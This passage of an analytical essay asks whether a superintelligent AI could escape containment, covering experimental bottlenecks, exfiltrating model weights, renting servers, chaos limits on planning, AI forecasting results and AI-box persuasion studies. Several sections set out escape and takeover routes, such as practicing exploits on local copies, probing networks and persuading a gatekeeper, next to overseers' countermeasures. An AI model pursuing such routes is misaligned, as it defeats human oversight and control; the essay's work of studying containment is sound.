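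*Think Twice* also argues that an AI could save time without reducing the number of experiments, by running each one faster or on a smaller scale, or by running many at once. The essay describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at the same time, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. These tests can run together because none depends on the result of another. If each experiment has to build on the last, a thousand laboratories may be no faster than one. A single unavoidable test can also set a minimum time for the whole project. If our ten-year project has to end by following patients for two years, it can never go more than five times as fast. A reader of *Think Twice* made a similar point about civilization as a whole, arguing that its slowest parts will hold back the rest, and gave the Large Hadron Collider as the best current example.

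Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning what one more unit of an input adds while the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei names five things that could limit what more intelligence adds once it is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and clinical trials, and the laws of physics. He even uses Kelly's example of particle physicists who are short of accelerator data.

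Unlike Kelly, Amodei expects several of these limits to loosen over time, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them. It might invent a better instrument, or learn from cells in a dish what used to require a live animal. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If experiments take 60% of the time in biology, that tenfold speedup would require cutting experimental time to a sixth, even if thought took no time.

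Amodei also thinks that still smarter systems would add less than people imagine, because the other limits would remain. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Another suggested that humanlike robots could make physical experiments at least ten times faster. If half the experimental time in our example goes to handling and half to waiting for cells to grow, robots that handle materials ten times as fast would cut the six years to 3.3, making the whole project about three times as fast as it was originally. To go much further, the AI would have to find experiments that involve less waiting.

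### AI in the laboratory

Part of the scenario Kelly attacked has since come true. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which often take months or years to determine the shape of a single protein. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades. This suggests that a machine can learn more from existing results than Kelly thought. It also supports his view that experiments must first produce those results, and few other fields have such a large and well-organized collection of them.

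In February 2025, Google announced an "AI co-scientist" built on its Gemini models. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question his team had worked on for about a decade. Within two days, it proposed the team's unpublished answer. Penadés said that having this hypothesis at the start would have saved years. However, one of the team's earlier papers contained a strong hint, and the system did not do the work of proving the answer, which had taken the team much of the decade.

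In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model designed experiments on making proteins without living cells, and robots ran them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, they cut the cost of production by 40%. Most of the time saved seems to have come from running thousands of tests in parallel. The AI was useful, but this falls far short of learning from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand.

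AI can speed up the early stages of drug development without speeding up the trials that follow. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. It says it went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. The candidate was ready in early 2021, but Insilico didn't publish results from a mid-stage trial until June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost some. Insilico still needed a larger trial to establish whether the drug works.

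Materials science is another test. In *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*, titotal reported that only about a quarter of the talks and posters at a leading conference on computational materials research focused on AI, and that language models hardly came up. Density functional theory was still the standard method. AI had greatly improved simulations of how atoms move by learning to estimate the forces between them with little computation, but titotal judged that two well-known projects, Google's AI-generated materials and a DeepMind version of density functional theory, had run into problems with accuracy or reliability. titotal works in this field but admits to having little experience with machine learning. Conferences also tend to present work from months earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. Even so, *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials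 Science*, a survey from February 2026, described faster autonomous discovery of useful new materials as one of the field's main challenges.

AlphaFold comes close to the bottom row of the table, but only for one narrow task with unusually abundant data. The other cases look more like the upper rows, and Amodei's tenfold speedup is still a forecast. So if a rogue AI's plan depended on a new technology, people would probably have months or years to notice.

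### Does an escape need new science?

Kelly's argument applies only in a weaker form to an escape over a network, which may need no laboratory, as MIRI's reply to Cegłowski suggests. Finding a flaw in a program also requires trial and error, but a trial can take a fraction of a second. If trials took up 5% of the work and thought the other 95%, infinitely fast thought would make the work 20 times faster, compared with 1.67 times in the laboratory. Much of the software companies use is freely available, so an AI with a computer to itself could practice on its own copy without anyone noticing.

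The system couldn't practice on everything. A laboratory's network has its own settings, passwords and alarms, which the system may be able to learn about only by probing them. Each probe takes little time but risks discovery. Overseers can increase that risk by limiting the number of attempts, setting up decoys that no legitimate task would touch, and changing details that the system might have learned in training. These measures apply Kelly's argument by making an escape depend on information the system can't get without doing something visible.

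Kelly's point about simulations also applies to the overseers, whose picture of a secure system is a model that leaves things out. Cryptographers have proved certain codes secure, but attackers still recovered the secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them. The proofs were correct but didn't account for timing. An AI looking for a way out doesn't have to defeat the protections its overseers have thought about if it can find something they left out. The unauthorized actions of AI agents in 2026, which a later section covers, make this more than a theoretical concern.

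The speed of a network connection limits how quickly an AI could copy itself elsewhere. To escape, a language model would need to take its weights, which are a very large file of numbers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the overseers allowed only one gigabyte of data out per day, it would take almost three years. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in 2025, mainly to make it harder for people to steal its models. Such a limit works however intelligent the system is, as long as the system can't turn it off, make itself much smaller or find another route.

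### Power, chips, repairs and hands

An escaped copy would need somewhere to run. The trillion-weight model would just about fit on one server with eight high-end AI chips. The server would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight American homes use on average. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the server would cost about $210,000 a year. That is a lot for a person but not for a business, and such a customer would hardly stand out at a large cloud company.

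The cloud company would also supply the electricity, cooling and repairs, and its technicians wouldn't need to know whom they were working for. The system would depend on people without being under their control. But it would have to keep paying its bills and pass any identity checks, and anyone who discovered it could turn off the server. Copies on many servers would be harder to eliminate, but each would add another account for investigators to find.

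Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 blog post, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", that large numbers of AIs could make up for lacking both bodies and superhuman intelligence. He pointed out that training an advanced AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training a human-level system would take 10^30 calculations and running one copy 10^14 calculations per second. The amount of computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each.

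None of these copies would have to be a genius. Karnofsky argued that if they shared a goal that conflicted with ours, they could coordinate, earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines, then work toward a site of their own that people couldn't easily shut down. Much of Kelly's argument doesn't apply to this scenario, because a population of that size could do ordinary work and run ordinary experiments in parallel. The scenario also doesn't depend on whether intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level.

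But the 300 million copies run on the developer's computers, and an escaped system would have to find its own. If one eight-chip server can run 50 copies at once, a million copies would need 20,000 servers, which would draw about 200 megawatts and cost more than $4 billion a year at the price above. That much hardware would fill a very large data center and would be hard to rent or steal unnoticed. The argument from numbers is therefore more worrying for systems that have not escaped, because a company might find millions of copies useful and choose to run them on its own hardware.

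AI systems would need much more than servers to become independent of people. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of them. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it can't replace a failed chip. New chips come from factories that rely on suppliers in many countries, and the most advanced factories use lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Power stations and transmission lines need maintenance too. No robot workforce can yet do all of these jobs, so a system that got rid of people too early would soon stop running.

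In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organization, considered the most extreme case, human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, then used published research and experts to look for one. They examined three possible means of extinction: nuclear war, engineered disease, and deliberate changes to the climate. They didn't try to estimate the probability of extinction.

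The researchers concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. Even a terrible nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by disease or climate manipulation, but either would probably require further action against the initial survivors. They found that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection, and be able to keep itself running after its human maintainers were gone.

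Kelly's argument is strongest for the last requirement, which involves building and testing an enormous amount of machinery in the physical world. But extinction requires much more than takeover does. An AI seeking power could leave the technicians at work in the power stations and chip factories, and would need to control only the people who give them orders.

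## How far ahead can a smarter planner see?

Gaining control over the people who give the orders could take years, and a plan that long depends on predicting what many people will do. Some skeptics think extra intelligence helps least with this kind of prediction. They argue from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the effect by accident in 1961 while repeating part of a weather simulation. He copied a starting value of 0.506 from a printout, but the first run had used 0.506127. The second run matched the first for a while, then gradually diverged until the two looked nothing alike. The equations were the same and involved no randomness, so the difference of one part in 4,000 in the starting value caused the change.

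### Why better measurement buys so little

In a chaotic system, a small error grows by roughly the same factor in each unit of time, like a debt at compound interest. If the error starts at size δ₀, then after a time t it has grown to

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is a number that sets how fast errors grow in that system. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the forecast horizon:

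T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even enormous improvements in measurement extend it only a little. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so each thousandfold improvement in precision adds about ten doubling times to the horizon. If errors double every day and a forecaster can see ten days ahead, a thousandfold improvement extends that to about twenty days and a millionfold improvement to about thirty.

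A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments, get more out of the same readings, or build a better model. None of this changes λ, because λ is a property of the system, and changing it requires altering the system itself.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimeters and is at least L = 5 centimeters from the next. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, it hits the curved disk at a spot where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least 2L/R times d, or five times the original error.

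| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimeters | 3.3 at most |
| 0.1 micrometers (a thousand times better) | 7.6 at most |
| 0.1 nanometers, the width of an atom (a million times better) | 11.9 at most |

After 12 bounces, an atom-sized error has grown to 2.4 centimeters, so the ball misses a disk it should have hit in the center. Heninger argues that no intelligence could do better, because under quantum mechanics, determining the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than we can, but not the twentieth.

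In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) extended this reasoning to any mind that obeys the laws of physics, however much memory or computing power it has. They were questioning the common assumption that there is a lot of room for improvement above the human level. A reader on LessWrong objected that limits on prediction and room for improvement are separate matters, since an AI could be unable to predict pinball and still be far more capable than any group of people. The objection seems right, because we can infer little about the capability gap from a limit on prediction unless we also know how close people already are to that limit.

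### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather forecasts have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast now is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. Forty years of this progress took computers millions of times faster and a fleet of satellites, roughly as we would expect if forecast range grows logarithmically.

In one way, the atmosphere is harder to predict than the formula suggests. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in the position of a thunderstorm can double within hours, while an error in a continent-sized weather system takes days. Each increase in the detail of the measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that errors at the largest scale take five days to spoil a forecast, and that each halving of the scale adds 63% as much time as the previous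 step, a ratio from a standard theory of turbulence. The total is 5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + ..., which never exceeds 13.5 days, however fine the measurements. The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, from September 2026, puts it at about 15 days.

Machine learning has reopened the question of where the limit lies. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures. Later that year, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind. For each forecast in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely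 as possible. This cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

Nobody could make tomorrow's forecast this way, because the adjustments used the outcome. Some of the adjustments also seem to have compensated for faults in GraphCast, since the same starting conditions cut the errors of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by no more than 21%. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so it would wrongly suggest that there is no limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted. The true limit may be somewhat beyond two weeks, but these results don't show that there is none.

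### The AI CEO and the AI advisor

Barak and Edelman apply the same reasoning to people and markets. They claim only that small causes can have large effects in a society, not that a society meets the formal definition of chaos. Nobody has measured λ for politics, so the horizon formula is an analogy here, and we can't use it to work out whether the limit is a month or ten years.

Barak and Edelman expect a sophisticated forecaster to beat a simple rule of thumb easily at short range, but by a shrinking margin further ahead. Eventually neither does better than a baseline such as "growth will be about average", which anyone can apply. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments and advised forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can settle and questions on which an expert would do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Effort helps with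 the questions in between. If most long-range strategic questions are ones on which experts do no better than chance, a vastly more intelligent strategist has little to gain from its intelligence.

Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI advisor simulates the effects of a decision, suggests what to do and explains why in terms people can check. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human managers would decide. An AI CEO chooses a strategy for the next decade that has no short explanation, and the company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end. Similarly, chess engines sometimes sacrifice a queen when only an enormous tree of possible replies can justify the move. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in a world much less predictable than a chessboard, or that a sensible board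 of directors would follow one blindly. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman gut feeling, but say that nothing in deep learning so far points to it.

They also think long-term planning is hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from a reward, which may come only at the end. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. The system then has almost no successes to learn from. A chess program can practice repeatedly from any position, but no one can reset a company to an earlier date and try again.

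The advisor arrangement itself restrains the AI, because a manager who insists on a checkable reason for every step will never carry out a plan she doesn't understand. It fails if the reasons are false and she can't tell, or if she gets tired of asking.

One reader of the skeptics' essay argued that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the skeptics must show that no such strategy exists. That standard is too strict because nobody can check every strategy, but the objection does show that an argument about typical plans can't rule out an exceptional one.

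There is also evidence that more skilled forecasters can see further ahead in human affairs. The Hindustan Times reports that in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, the best forecasters were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. These forecasters were all human, and the gap between them and an AI could be larger.

### Steering without seeing far

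Heninger's article also contains the start of a reply to the skeptics. Some people are much better at pinball than others, although none can predict a dozen bounces. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper. They keep it away from the disks when they can. In a LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one reader said that control usually works this way, because it is foolish to get into situations that demand genius when you could avoid them.

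An agent can also correct its course as it goes. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 millimeters and nudge the ball back on course after every second bounce. The error would grow 25-fold between nudges, to about 2.5 millimeters, and then start again from 0.1. The player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely without predicting more than two bounces ahead. The nudges can be small because chaos soon amplifies their effect. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular path.

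An agent with good feedback needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction. But feedback requires receiving information and taking actions, and overseers control both as long as the system hasn't escaped. A system that must submit its whole plan for approval and can't revise it partway through has to predict every event that affects the outcome, while one that works for days with a live internet connection can correct itself thousands of times. Limiting how often a system can observe and act may therefore do more to stop a long plan than limiting how well it can think.

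Other plans need little foresight because they pay off in most futures. An insurance company can make money without knowing which houses will burn down, because it knows roughly how many will. In *The Structure of Opacity*, the blogger rfarell accepts that no superintelligence could be an oracle but says it could still find actions that work across many possible futures. Money, computing power and extra copies of itself would be useful to a power-seeking AI under almost any government. It could gather them first and decide how to use them later, and the gathering would give overseers something definite to watch for.

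An agent can also make its surroundings more predictable, as farmers do with irrigation and companies do with long contracts. Software is already one of the least chaotic environments an AI could plan in, because engineers design computers to give the same output for the same input. Overseers can restore some unpredictability, for example by inspecting a system's logs at times chosen by a fair draw, which no AI could predict, however intelligent.

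A short plan, such as an escape over a network, may not need any of these methods, because little is likely to change in the few hours it takes.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

In a 2025 essay shared through their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor turned the skeptical view into a testable prediction. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools", at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They argued that such events contain a lot of irreducible error, which limits any forecaster's accuracy, and that human performance "is essentially near that limit".

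oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replied that people can't judge from their own limited understanding how random the world is. Scientists' methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy, for example, before AlphaFold reached about 90%. This shows that people can mistake a hard problem for an impossible one. But a protein has a definite shape that anyone can measure today, while an election depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

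In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters had beaten every AI system so far, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, AI had apparently caught up on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

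The institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. The values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. So the test couldn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Cassi's system ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so they require more judgment than questions about, say, stock prices.

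Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although research has found that teams do better. An AI system may also just be repeating market prices, in which case it predicts no better than anyone else who can read them. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the testers showed it (1 would be a perfect match).

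The Metaculus Cup answers the first objection better, because humans and AI systems answer the same questions over the same months. An AI came third in the spring 2026 cup. In the summer cup, which ended on September 5, AI systems came first, second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. The winning bot, which Jeffrey Liang built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

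The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only four months. The scoring also rewards being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which favors a program that can update every forecast every day. The results of Metaculus's own bots show how much a ranking depends on which competitors are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that one such bot ranked 33rd in the spring cup both against all 1,130 humans and against only the 54 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions.

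Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. The author thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. In half an hour, it can do work that would take the author a week. This suggests that lack of time partly limited human forecasters, and that some error that looked irreducible came from documents nobody had read.

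Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, has not failed, because nobody has shown AI meaningfully outperforming teams of trained people who have their own tools. But AI systems went from trailing the best individuals to roughly matching them within about a year, and their progress has not yet plateaued.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much better forecasting could get by comparing the possible gain with earlier ones, such as the lead of chess engines over grandmasters. The comparisons suggest that when a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens, the best possible forecaster would on average have given it 54% to 62%. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, calls the method unconvincing as proof, and some of the conversions behind these figures are guesses. If he is roughly right, the advantage could make a gambler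 rich over thousands of bets, but it would help an AI much less if it had to stake everything on one plan.

### From forecasting to planning

A planner also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and AI systems have a weaker record on such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had, about a year earlier, tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

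Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead a planner. A weak economy might both help the Democrats win and lead to a crash, in which case their victory wouldn't have caused the crash. To separate causes from mere correlations, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with an election.

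Long-range forecasts are even harder to test. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7% within five minutes, but he will have to wait 14 years for the outcome, and one outcome won't show whether 7% was a good estimate. Barak and Edelman's claim is about forecasts this far ahead, so the tournament results hardly test it.

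Overseers also depend on forecasts, in their case about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have done worst in this field because they have underestimated the speed of progress every year. They usually start from how often something has happened in the past, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. A laboratory that designs restraints for the system it expects to have next year may therefore need to allow for a more capable one.

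### Longer tasks are not longer forecasts

People sometimes cite a different kind of horizon as evidence that AI systems are becoming long-term planners. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

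| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The last two come from later reports by METR and Anthropic. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, so some of these values may be slightly high. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. The figures are for tasks that models complete half the time, and the tasks they can do dependably are shorter.

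A model's task horizon, or how much work it can get through, is different from a forecast horizon, which is how far into the future anyone can see. Writing a program might take a person 16 hours but require no predictions about the outside world, and a model can run its code, read the error messages and try again. Betting on an election two years away takes a minute, but nobody can check the answer until the votes are counted. Nearly all of METR's tasks are short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because someone can judge the result as soon as the work is finished. Barak and Edelman predicted rapid progress of this kind for AI engineers, and it is little evidence of how well AI would do as CEOs.

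The growth in task horizons weakens the skeptics' argument about training. A 16-hour task can involve hundreds of steps, and developers have evidently taught models to recover from mistakes. For containment, the task horizon is probably the more important of the two. Escaping a computer network is also a technical task, with error messages to learn from, and an AI that succeeded only half the time would still be very dangerous.

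## Can a smarter system talk its way out?

Overseers can disconnect an AI from every network, but somebody still has to read what it writes, or there is no reason to run it. A system that can only talk has to act through its readers, and it might persuade one of them to break a rule, for example by connecting it to the internet.

Skeptics doubt that extra intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive. Barak and Edelman give the example of a child who won't give up a toy. Like Hawking's cat, the child can refuse without winning an argument. If adults are similar, the listener limits what persuasion can achieve, and an AI far smarter than humans might be no more persuasive than a good salesman.

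In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They stress self-interest because people in many tests of AI persuasion give up little or nothing by being persuaded, as when they change an answer on a survey.

Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought no amount of security around the hardware would help, because "Humans are not secure", and a mind much smarter than ours could make its guard want to release it.

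### The AI-box games

In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing this claim with a role-playing game. One person plays an AI and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they held out. Both let him out, though they had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded.

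The rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, restrict both players. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. The AI player also decides the results of any tests the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The gatekeeper decides alone, with no committee or real friends to consult. Neither player may reveal anything but the result unless both agree.

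Yudkowsky played three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the other two. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he stopped after that because he disliked what losing did to him. The gatekeeper he beat said afterward that he had tried to be indifferent to the money, and that he still supported boxing AI systems.

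Other people have repeated the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI in 2013, and proposed new rules requiring the gatekeeper to pay attention. Tuxedage had lost as the AI earlier that year and lost two more games a few weeks later. By then a game cost $300, plus $450 if the AI won. Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that AI victories were the exception. The gatekeeper who had let the AI out decided, after thinking it over, that this had been a mistake. Another player described a defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

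These games are weak evidence for either side. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage refused to publish their transcripts, so outsiders can't judge how a real guard would have responded. The players were volunteers, many of them already interested in AI risk, and nobody knows how many games went unreported. We learn little about what a more intelligent system could do from a human's failure to persuade the gatekeeper. The stakes were also low, since a gatekeeper who gave in lost only a few dollars and didn't release a real AI.

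Yudkowsky's record is weak evidence that people hold out when the stakes are real. Both of his losses came in the three games played for larger sums, but if money made no difference, two losses among five games would still both fall in those three 30% of the time. A real guard would also face real temptations, because an actual AI might have a working cure to offer.

Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they count against the common argument that a person who can't imagine being persuaded is therefore safe.

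### Bigger models, single messages

Experiments with real AI systems have been much larger, though none involved a guard. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, led three of the most important. The first, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is the best evidence for the skeptics.

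The researchers had 24 language models write 720 short messages about 10 American political issues, such as immigration and health care. They recruited 25,982 adults in the United States. Some read one message from a model or a human writer, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the position in question on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of a message is the difference in average agreement between its readers and the control group.

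A message from a model of average size, with 37.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), moved readers by 5.77 points. The effect grew with the logarithm of size:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 ln(N / 37.9 billion)

where N is the number of parameters. By this formula, a model with 7 billion parameters moves readers by 3.6 points, one with 70 billion by 6.5 and one with 700 billion by 9.4. Each tenfold increase adds the same 2.9 points, but the second one takes 630 billion extra parameters and the first only 63 billion.

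A logarithm never stops rising, so this formula shows diminishing returns without a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues then tried other curves, and the best-fitting one levels off. It suggests that a model 10 times larger than one with 300 billion parameters would gain less than 1 point, compared with 2.9 under the logarithmic formula. A model 100 times larger would gain about 1.25 points, compared with 5.8. These are extrapolations well beyond the assumed size of the largest models in the study.

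Persuasiveness probably leveled off because the best models already wrote clearly and stayed on topic every time, so they had no room to improve in that respect. Small models sometimes wrote badly or wandered off topic, and larger ones did so less often. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

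The researchers had not trained any of these models to persuade. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), they estimated a ceiling of about 12 points and warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

### What conversation and training add

The second experiment tested that possibility and also let people reply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports studies of 76,977 adults in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

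| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of one message | 2.9 |
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of one message | 3.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The first two rows are consistent with the earlier study's finding that persuasiveness grows more slowly as models get larger. But OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o increased its persuasiveness more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing. Extra training aimed at persuasion also raised a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

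The two studies are consistent. The curve for size shows what happens when developers make a model bigger and change nothing else. Different training, or a conversation instead of a leaflet, can make models of every size more persuasive. Size is also only a rough guide to intelligence, and a system can become more persuasive without becoming more intelligent in general. Overseers who judged the danger by a model's size would have missed most of the change in GPT-4o's persuasiveness.

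Studies disagree about the effect of conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor customized messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both teams found that customizing helps little, if at all. On conversation, the British result deserves more weight because it comes from very large samples and appeared with two models.

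The number of factual claims a system makes seems to drive the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the systems were most persuasive when they made the most factual claims, whether or not they were true. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

### Against champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, which neither of the other two studies did. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated a political position, chatted by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants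 did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, by an estimate that treats each experiment separately. The debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

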